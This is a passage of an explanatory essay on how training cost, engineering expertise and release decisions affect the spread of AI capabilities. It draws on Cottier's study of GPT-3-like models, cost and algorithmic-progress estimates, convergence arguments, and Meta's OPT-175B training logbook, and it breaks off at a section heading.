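# How cost, expertise and release caution affect the spread of AI capabilities

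## What diffusion is, and the argument that cost, skill and caution slow it

In writing on artificial intelligence, diffusion means the spread of a capability from the developer that first reaches it to others, such as rival laboratories, universities, small companies, governments, or anyone with an internet connection. The word also covers the spread of the trained models, code, datasets and know-how behind the capability. The speed of diffusion affects how many organisations can compete at the front of the field and how many people can misuse a dangerous capability.

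OpenAI, an American laboratory, published GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, and it was more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI's previous one, GPT-2. Seven months later DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had trained a better model, Gopher. Researchers outside such companies waited 23 months for a roughly equal model that they could download, Meta's OPT-175B. Both figures come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study that Ben Cottier completed in late 2022. The length of a lag depends on which group is being measured.

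The wait was different for other groups. People who only wanted to use GPT-3 hardly waited. By July 2020, early users were posting code that the model, running on OpenAI's servers, had written for them. The general public learned of Gopher only in December 2021, when DeepMind published *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a year after training had ended. Meta gave OPT-175B on request to people in academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, a group Cottier estimates at hundreds to thousands of researchers. He was 90% confident that, as of mid-November 2022, there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately. GLM-130B, a Chinese model released in August 2022, came close, though his two statements about its download terms conflict.

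Whether two models count as "roughly equal" also depends on the threshold chosen. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, which only just meets Cottier's threshold, one he calls somewhat arbitrary. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that their model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks but fell behind GPT-3 on average when the prompt included worked examples. Under a stricter threshold, OPT-175B would not have counted as roughly equal, and the lag would have been longer than 23 months.

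### Models, weights and access

Developers create a model by training it. They start with a network of random numbers, feed it text, and have a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the network's predictions. The final numbers are the model's weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Researchers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B, a model of similar size, on 992 chips that each performed up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take all 992 chips about 25 days without interruptions.

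Inference is the use of the finished weights to produce output. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, although the total is large for a service with millions of users. The weights are a large file, about 350 gigabytes for GPT-3 at two bytes per number. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

A developer can offer its model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines and customers send in requests, so the developer can charge, refuse a customer, limit what the model does, or end the service. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, alter the model and run it as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

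### The routes by which a capability spreads

Cottier classifies the ways of acquiring a model, dataset or method by their final step. The simplest is open publication, in which the developer makes it public or permits someone else to. Replication takes more work, because a second team has to train a model from scratch with the same design as the original and come within 2% of its performance on the same tests. OPT-175B was the only successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 that he found. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but failed.

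In incremental research, a second team slightly changes an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. Gopher, which has 280 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, was developed this way. Multiple discovery occurs when two groups reach the same result independently. Cottier's introduction to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* names theft and leaks, through which people obtain a model without its developer's approval. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify. The second developer trains its own weights, as in replication, but gets its training data by querying the original model.

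How a capability spreads determines who benefits from it. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-class models that came from incremental research before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. For two years, the capability therefore spread almost entirely among well-funded organisations. After OPT-175B's weights became available in May 2022, he estimates, more people could get them than had ever built such a model. He thinks multiple discovery played little part. He guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another group would have taken about six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months) either to build a model of GPT-3's ability or to discover the regularities in how models improve with size that made it possible.

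Knowledge of how to build models tends to spread before the models themselves. In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers published details of the training process, design and settings, even where they withheld the weights. Public tools, datasets, smaller models and accumulated details of method then make the next full-size model easier for others to build, a process Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade".

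### The argument in four premises

The argument that diffusion is slow combines four claims.

Premise 1 is that training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, costs more than most actors can pay.

Premise 2 (skill): Few people know how to train such a model.

Premise 3 (running): Even an actor who has the weights faces a further hurdle in the cost and difficulty of running them.

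Premise 4 (withholding): The few developers who can build such models hold them back, or hold back the knowledge behind them.

Conclusion: A capability that one laboratory reaches stays out of most other hands for substantially longer than it otherwise would.

To establish the cost premise, its defender has to name a group, show that the price exceeds what that group can raise, and show that it stays there for some time. Cottier estimates that the computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B in 2022. Cost would therefore have delayed a group with $2 million by about two years, but not excluded it for good. A group may also be able to exceed its own budget if somebody lends it a supercomputer, as French research agencies did for BLOOM, an open-weight model released in 2022.

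Expertise is a separate barrier from cost only if companies cannot hire a competent team at market salaries. Cottier estimates that a core team needs at least two years of collective experience with large language models. It is unclear how many such teams could form, and how much work they could save by using public code and papers.

Only people who have a model's weights face the cost of running it, so this cost is the one barrier that remains after an open-weight release. It causes a delay only if the intended use needs more computing or staff than the new holder can muster. A year-long propaganda campaign needs far more of both than producing a few pages of text a day, but Cottier judged that for models in GPT-3's class, even large deployments cost much less than development.

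The claim that withholding a model slows diffusion is the hardest of the three to establish. One developer's refusal to release a model delays others only until another developer releases one good enough for the same task, so the argument requires nearly every developer able to build such a model to withhold it. It also requires the developer to withhold what followers actually lack. In 2020 OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, but DeepMind and Google did not need them because they already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size. GPT-3's publicised success gave them that insight.

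Withholding a model can also prompt others to build their own version. Zhang and colleagues said they built OPT partly because only a few rich laboratories had full access to large language models, while everyone else had at most a paid service and could not study how the models worked. OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-3's weights thus delayed outside researchers, but it also helped motivate the project that gave them a model to study.

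The premises depend on each other. The cost of training doesn't matter to anyone who can download the trained model, and keeping weights secret does little to protect a model that a graduate student could afford to train. Cottier attributes the slow spread of GPT-3-class models to the combination of very high training costs and unpublished weights. He expected that if training stopped being so expensive, diffusion would be harder to limit and would depend more on how well developers guarded their methods.

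The claim that *caution* slows diffusion is partly a claim about motive. The incentives for secrecy that Cottier lists include keeping a lead over competitors, protecting commercial property, avoiding regulation and reducing the risk of misuse. The motive doesn't affect how long a follower waits for a given model, but it matters for predicting future releases, because a developer that withholds a model for profit will release it once that becomes more profitable.

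### Lag and counterfactual delay

A lag is the observed time between two dates. A counterfactual delay is the part of that lag that would not have occurred without a particular barrier or decision, so identifying one requires a claim about causes.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finishes a model in January and keeps the method secret until July. A rival starts six months of training in July, once it has both the method and the chips it needs, and finishes the following January, a lag of twelve months. If the rival had the chips from the start, secrecy delayed it by six months, because immediate publication would have let it finish in July. If the chips arrived only in July, secrecy caused no delay, because the rival could not have started training sooner. More generally, if the method becomes available after *m* months, the chips arrive after *c* months and training takes *t* months,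 the lag is max(*m*, *c*) + *t*, and the delay due to secrecy is max(0, *m* − *c*).

In the second version, the method and the chips both arrive in July, so lifting the secrecy alone saves no time, and neither does ending the chip shortage alone, but doing both saves six months. Barriers that operate at the same time do not each account for a separate share of the lag, so there may be no answer to what percentage of GPT-3's 23 months was due to caution.

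How much delay OpenAI caused also depends heavily on which of its decisions one imagines reversed. Had it posted GPT-3's weights in May 2020, outside researchers would have had them at once, so on that comparison its decision accounts for all 23 months. Publishing only the training code would have saved far less time. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of public code delayed Meta's project by two weeks, with a 90% interval of one to six weeks. The training run that Zhang and colleagues describe lasted about two months, so Meta spent most of the 23 months not training the model. The dates do not show whether it was waiting for cheaper chips, the right staff, or a reason to build the model.

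### Cottier's study and its limits

Cottier made the most detailed early attempt to separate these causes. He spent about 500 hours on it, mostly during a fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He studied nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which meant that they used all their weights for every prediction, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. The other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. He gathered dates, costs, team sizes and release decisions from public sources, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He concluded that access to computing power had been the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He did not find data or algorithmic ideas to be serious bottlenecks, since data was comparatively cheap and most of the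 ideas were public.

Many of Cottier's estimates span a factor of ten, and his few cases come from one narrow field. He says many of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. In the notes to his database, he warns that the data are incomplete and that the sources are not always the most reliable available. He got no relevant information from the people who built most of the nine models.

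The evidence available to him was also limited, because public records show only the models that somebody chose to announce. Gopher existed for a year before DeepMind published anything about it, so an outsider relying on publications in mid-2021 would have missed it. If other laboratories had unannounced models of the same class, the true lag among leading developers was shorter than it appears. Theft is even less likely to leave a public trace, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

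The study is also old for this field. Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022 and took little account of anything later, which leaves out ChatGPT and what followed. He set leaks and espionage aside because they did not seem to have played a part by then. But in March 2023 somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, a newer Meta model, on a public forum, one week after Meta began taking requests for access.

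## The cost of training and how fast it falls

An outsider can estimate the computing cost of a training run from the size of the model, the amount of text, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed that the developer achieves, and the price of an hour on a chip. The estimate starts with the number of operations:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. To predict one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Some newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for them *N* includes only that fraction.

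Chips rarely reach their advertised speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of peak speed that a developer achieves is the utilisation. If a chip's peak speed is *s* operations a second, the utilisation is *u* and the rental price is *p* dollars an hour, then

cost = *C* ÷ (*s* × *u* × 3,600) × *p*

where 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

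GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so *C* is about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows what that many operations would cost on two generations of Nvidia chip: the V100, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the A100, which Meta used for OPT-175B. The hourly prices are illustrative.

| | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 125 | 312 |
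| Utilisation | 22% | 47% |
| Achieved speed (trillion operations a second) | 28 | 147 |
| Chip-hours needed | 3.1 million | 0.6 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Cost of the run | $4.7 million | $1.2 million |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a minimum of $4.6 million in cloud computing for GPT-3, which is close to the V100 result. Cottier's estimate is $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. At the speed in the table, $12 million implies a price of about $3.80 per chip-hour. Lower utilisation would also raise the cost, so it is unsurprising that careful estimates of the same run differ by a factor of two or three.

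Cottier estimates that training OPT-175B cost $1.7 million (90% interval: $1.5 million to $2.3 million). The table gives $1.2 million, a figure that assumes nothing goes wrong. Meta occupied its 992 chips for about two months, or 1.4 million chip-hours, which comes to $2.9 million at $2 an hour. Cottier's estimate lies between that amount and the table's.

Cottier attributes part of the sevenfold drop from GPT-3 to OPT-175B to the newer chip, which can be up to six times as efficient. OPT came too early to benefit from DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. According to Cottier, a smaller model trained on more text, as DeepMind recommended, matches GPT-3 for about a third of the computing cost. That would reduce the table's $1.2 million to $0.4 million, which roughly agrees with a 2022 claim by the company Mosaic,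 reported by Pilz and colleagues, that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price.

### What a headline figure covers

In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.6 million, and many news reports repeated that sum as the price of the model. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the sum covers only the official training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The sum also assumes that the chips were rented. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a listing from the research institute Epoch AI, so buying the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

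The difference between the final run and the whole project is large in the older cases too. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3, including trial and error and preliminary experiments, cost $49 million (90% interval: $15 million to $130 million), about 4.1 times the cost of the final run. For Meta's OPT-175B, the estimate is $6 million ($4 million to $10 million), about 3.5 times the cost of the final run. Meta spent this much even though it had OpenAI's paper, which might have been expected to let it skip most of the experiments.

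Other costs were small compared with computing. Cottier estimates that salaries for a project of this kind average $1.7 million, a sixteenth of the computing cost, and that producing GPT-3's raw training text cost about $660,000. His salary figure excludes benefits and the expense of recruiting people skilled enough to do the work.

A group with $2 million in 2022 could have paid for OPT-175B's final run, but not for the whole project as Meta carried it out. Cottier judged that replicating GPT-3 on a total computing budget of about $2 million would take talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a team could afford failed attempts and less efficient training, so it would need less skill. Money and expertise can partly substitute for each other, so the price of replicating GPT-3 depends on the team.

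### The price of the frontier in 2025 and 2026

While the price of GPT-3's performance fell, leading developers spent more on each new model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The estimate amortises hardware costs, charging each training run for the share of the hardware's useful life it uses. A summary of the work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars to train by 2027.

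Training costs appear to have grown faster in recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Epoch's other figures roughly agree. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

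The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3. If xAI used Nvidia H100 chips at 400 trillion operations a second each, about 40% of their peak, the run would have taken 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. On 100,000 chips, it would have lasted nearly five months.

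That result fits the general level of costs in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates and shows a record of hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. But a tenfold rise over about three years is only a little more than a doubling each year, well short of 3.5-fold. The chart may omit expensive runs that developers have kept quiet, since it includes only models for which somebody has an estimate, or the records may have grown more slowly than the longer trend. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

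The formula has also become less reliable at the frontier. It counts a single pass over a body of text, but capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In some of these techniques, the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, so the developer pays both to generate the attempts and to train on the successful ones.

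AI companies' total budgets are far larger than the cost of any one training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A $700 million run would use 1.4% of that $50 billion. Much of the rest goes to experiments and serving customers, so an actor who could pay for one frontier run would still be far from matching a frontier laboratory.

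### When money does not buy chips

The formula assumes that chips can be bought or rented at the going price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year on capital projects and still not buy enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the long-run growth rate of frontier training runs. If both trends hold, each new frontier run will take a larger share of the world's new chips, and a newcomer will have to outbid companies that order years ahead.

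Governments can also restrict who can buy chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800, which DeepSeek used, to comply with the first version of the rules, but a year later the United States banned its sale to China too. Even a Chinese laboratory with unlimited money could not then legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and estimates of training cost in dollars don't account for this limit on supply.

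Cottier ranks donated computing as the second most important factor that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, after the publicity about GPT-3 itself. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, supplied the chips on which EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. The French agencies CNRS and GENCI gave BLOOM supercomputer time worth an estimated €3 million. Even with sponsorship, EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, and a public agency that can spare €3 million of machine time may not be able to offer comparable support for a run that costs $700 million.

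### The falling price of a fixed capability

The main objection to the cost premise is that it compares a follower's budget with a price that doesn't stay put. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, converts an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, converts operations into performance *p*:

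*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

Both functions improve with time, so the same performance costs less each year. The paper's example is training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

For language models, progress in methods has been measured less well than progress in chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls to about a third each year as methods improve. It fits published results from 2012 to 2023 with an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights and amount of training text, counting each weight and word for more in later years to represent better methods. The estimate covers only initial training. *A Rosetta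 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses scores on many tests, estimates that the compute needed falls to about a sixth each year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives much higher figures. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He took models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared their scores on a combined index of ten tests. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and used the slope to estimate how fast the compute needed falls each year. The median annual fall across levels was 16-fold. An average using weights he chose by judgement was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

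The slopes for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold. A critic commenting on Scher's post argued that such erratic results made the method unreliable, and that the high numbers came from two famously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim about the two models but still considered the method unreliable. Their forecasts for the coming year were closer than this exchange suggested. Scher expected about 20-fold progress, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the critic's central forecast for a particular score worked out at about 13-fold.

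Scher estimates what he calls catch-up, or how quickly others can reach a level that somebody has already reached, which is the quantity that matters for the spread of AI capabilities. But followers may not benefit from all of the measured fall in training costs, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on well-known tests. Some newer models also get their scores partly by computing for longer when they answer, which moves expense from training to use.

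Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, also makes it harder to measure how fast training costs fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews the estimates, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates usually count only the student's training compute and leave out the teacher's. Distillation does lower a follower's training costs, but only after a leader has paid to train the teacher, and only if the follower can query it.

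The gains may also depend on scale. In experiments described in Epoch AI's essay, researchers trained an older kind of network and a modern one on increasing amounts of compute. The modern design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern continues, a follower with a small budget gets less from each new method than the leader who publishes it. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers applied the result to runs five orders of magnitude larger.

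The essay's overall guess is tenfold progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though it warns that the guess might differ on another day. It also includes a comparison that is easier to check than the statistical models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

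### How long until a small budget suffices

Suppose that a model costs *C* dollars to train today, that a follower has a budget of *B* dollars, and that the cost of reaching the same performance falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *B* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*g*)

The factor *g* is the annual gain from better methods multiplied by the annual gain from cheaper chips, so a threefold gain in methods and a 1.49-fold gain in chips make *g* about 4.5. For a $300 million model and an actor with $3 million, *C*/*B* is 100, and the wait is 4.61 ÷ 1.50, or 3.1 years. With Scher's median estimate of a 16-fold annual gain in methods, *g* is about 24 and the wait is 4.61 ÷ 3.17, or about 17 months. The table also gives the wait for the other estimates.

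| Annual fall in compute needed | *g*, with cheaper chips | Years until $3 million suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 3-fold | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 16-fold | 24 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 89 | 1.0 |

Because the formula contains a logarithm, even a very high price gives the leader only a modest lead. Raising the cost from $300 million to $3 billion adds 1.5 years at the slower of the two rates above and about nine months at the faster one. If the follower has to spend four times the price of the final run because of experiments, as the developers of GPT-3 did, that adds eleven months at the slower rate or five at the faster one.

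The GPT-3 cases support the slower rate. Training cost fell from $12 million to $1.7 million in two years, or 2.7-fold a year, and including DeepMind's threefold saving raises the rate to 4.6-fold. But two years around 2021 are weak evidence about the rate in 2026, and Scher's data begin after these cases end.

In the first row of the table, where only chips get cheaper, the follower waits more than eleven years. Most of the fall in price therefore comes from better algorithms and data, which the follower can use only if somebody publishes, leaks, sells or reinvents them. A laboratory that kept its methods secret could lengthen the wait considerably if nobody else found equivalents. The first row also applies to an actor who can buy new chips but lacks the people to use new methods.

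If the follower's budget doubles each year, *g* in the formula is twice as large, and the wait falls from 3.1 years to 2.1.

### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues accept that prices fall but dispute the consequences. They argue that rising compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys more performance each year, for the largest investors as well as everyone else. By the time a small developer can afford the previous frontier level of performance, the leaders have used the same cheaper chips and better methods to go further.

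In the $300 million example, the small actor can train the model for $3 million after 3.1 years at the slower rate. If the leader's spending has meanwhile grown 3.5-fold a year, it now spends about $14 billion on a run, and each dollar buys 100 times as much as before. Measured in units of the original model's training compute, the small actor's run is 1 and the leader's is about 4,700. Few people would expect spending to keep growing at that rate for long, but even with flat spending the leader's run would be 100.

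The cost of training can stop limiting access to a particular capability while still limiting access to the frontier. Which of these matters depends on the risk or benefit in question. For an attacker who wants to find a certain kind of software flaw, a model that can do so is enough, even if better models exist. A company that sells the best coding assistant cares mainly about its lead over the next best. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the largest investors and spread later. The delay gives governments and developers time to prepare defences, perhaps with the help of the stronger models.

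Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and a better one is of no use. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades and followers catch up. In direct competition, such as trading or litigation, a slight lead may bring most of the reward, so a narrow gap can matter as much as a wide one.

### Whether small budgets converge on the frontier

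If most useful tasks have ceilings, the leaders' advantage should eventually disappear. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument mathematically. They compare a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every run. Their measure of performance is loss, the size of a model's error in predicting text, which falls with training compute *C* according to

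*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of computing removes. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold for everyone, while the leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold.

With these numbers, the gap in loss grows for about 3.3 years, peaks at 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years it is 0.09, even though the leader then spends about $340 million a run and the meek developer $1,000. The gap shrinks because the leader reached the flat part of the curve early, where further spending reduces loss only slightly, while the meek developer is still on the steeper part. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap grows for about ten years under an older estimate of the curve, in which loss falls more slowly with compute.

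Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. Commercial models in a fixed range of low usage prices have moved closer to the best models, but that comparison concerns the cost of running a model, not training it. For training budgets, they had to use the number of weights as a rough proxy, and on that measure the gap appeared constant or widening. They also doubt that the argument applies to models that learn from their own attempts at problems, since such models are no longer approaching a fixed body of human text.

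A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson qualified the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that if the leader's spending grows at any exponential rate, the gap must close on every measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit. On measures without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given some mild conditions on the curve). That function rises only from 3.99 to 4.12 between GPT-3 and Grok 4, a 1,600-fold increase in compute. Most of the unlimited measures in use grow faster than this, so the leader's advantage on them persists.

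But the same ability often has measures of both kinds. Suppose that a task consists of many steps and a model fails each step with probability *ε*. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps. If a leader has an error rate of 0.1% and a follower has one of 1%, their accuracy per step differs by 0.9 percentage points, and they can complete tasks of about 690 and 69 steps. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the difference in accuracy shrinks to 0.09 points, while the difference in task length grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200. Someone who checks a model's work after every step would say that the follower had nearly caught up, while someone who wants to hand over a whole project would say that the leader's advantage had grown.

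Chess programs still improve against one another when given more computing power, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. For anyone who only wants to beat human players, the extra computing power stopped mattering long ago.

A developer can also fall further behind the frontier in time even as their scores converge. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer on a constant budget advances at about 55% of the frontier's speed. If both start at the same point, the constant-budget developer reaches the frontier's third-year position after 5.5 years and its sixth-year position after 10.9, so the lag grows from 2.5 years to 4.9. Real followers seldom hold their budgets constant, however, and Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models have often matched proprietary ones in less than a year.

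The appropriate measure for dangerous capabilities depends on how the harm arises. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms depend mainly on a threshold, such as whether a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Restrictions on chips only delay the point at which cheap models cross that threshold, and once they do, a better frontier model does not remove the danger. Other harms depend on quantities without an obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can strike or how quickly. In these cases, actors with large budgets may keep their advantage, and the outcome also depends on how much computing the defenders can afford.

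## The expertise needed to train a large model

A developer that can pay for the chips still needs people who can make a thousand of them work together for weeks. The most detailed public record of that work is the 114-page logbook of Meta's OPT-175B, in which the engineers on call noted what broke and what they did about it. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that the company was publishing its notes so that others could build on the work, and that the notes disclosed the "human overhead" of training such a model.

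### What the work consists of

GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, and each of the chips Meta used holds only 80. Training also requires storing the latest adjustment to every weight and two running averages of past adjustments. This brings the total to roughly 2,100 gigabytes, which needs 27 chips, before counting any intermediate results. Engineers can split the arithmetic of each layer among several chips (tensor parallelism), put different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism), or give each chip a slice of the weights and let it fetch the rest when needed (sharding). Meta combined sharding with tensor parallelism.

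A mistake in this division doesn't necessarily stop the program. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the logbook, Meta's team wasted some early tuning runs because of a bug in the tensor-parallel code that it found only later.

Splitting a model across chips also makes them wait for one another, which lowers utilisation. OPT-175B's reported utilisation was about twice GPT-3's, but Cottier doubts that such figures are comparable, because a developer might report an average, a single reading or the highest value during the run.

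Preparing the training text takes judgement as well as labour. Zhang and colleagues assembled theirs from existing collections, including the Pile, a public dataset made by EleutherAI. They removed near-duplicate documents, of which the Pile had many. They kept only the longest chain of replies in each Reddit discussion, discarding about two-thirds of the Reddit text. They also dropped parts of the Pile that seemed to make training unstable in tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights.

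Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses rather than values the model learns. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Training can fail if the rate is too high and wastes computing if it is too low. Developers usually try many settings on small models and look for a pattern, but the best settings change with model size. Meta's OPT-175B team had 1,024 chips for three months, too little for a broad search, so it largely copied GPT-3's published settings.

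Those settings did not keep the run stable. At several points the model's prediction error, which should fall during training, began to climb. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and resumed training with a lower learning rate. They learned to pick checkpoints at which certain internal quantities still looked healthy. They also tried a simpler rule for updating the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. This was run 12, which they had started with different settings after abandoning run 11, another full-scale attempt.

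Hardware failures were even more frequent. Zhang and colleagues report swapping out over 100 machines and restarting the run manually at least 35 times in two months. They estimate that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts, which makes nearly two interruptions a day. *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes, compares the computation the run required with the dates in the logbook and concludes that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. This calculation uses the top chip speed that Meta quoted, so the true share was higher if the chips' average speed was lower.

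If chips fail at the same rate in a larger cluster and any failure stops the run, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every eight minutes. Nobody can restart a run by hand that often, so larger runs need software that recovers automatically and people who can write it. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) list "At scale, failure is the default" among the lessons in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, a talk about training the AuroraGPT models. Their remedy has three layers of recovery, for the whole job, a single machine and a single process.

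General skill with large computers is only part of the expertise needed to train a large model. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), an American government laboratory with some of the world's largest supercomputers, teaches a course session on training language models for people who know high-performance computing but may never have trained such a model at scale. Basic setup can also cause trouble, as it did for Imbue, an American start-up that built its own training cluster. The clocks on its new machines were at first so wrong that security checks failed and the machines could not install software.

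### Following a recipe and finding one

OpenAI's researchers had to decide that a model of GPT-3's size was worth building, and to find settings for a size nobody had tried. Meta's engineers knew that a model of that size and design would work, because OpenAI had already trained one. Their difficulties were in carrying out a known plan. Cottier ranked expertise second among the obstacles followers face, and by expertise he meant the skill to carry out such a plan.

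EleutherAI's experience shows how much a new training method can change what a team can do with the same skills. The group finished training GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights, in January 2022, and Cottier estimates that this took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. Two months later, DeepMind published its case for training smaller models on more text. Cottier calculates that a model trained this way, with only 15 billion weights and about 1.2 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3 using 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, 13% more computing than EleutherAI had just used. EleutherAI would still have needed far more text to train such a model, but its engineers had already trained a larger and harder one.

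The better recipe also made the engineering easier for later developers. By the same arithmetic, a model with 15 billion weights needs about 180 gigabytes of memory during training, which fits on three chips instead of 27.

### Team size and experience

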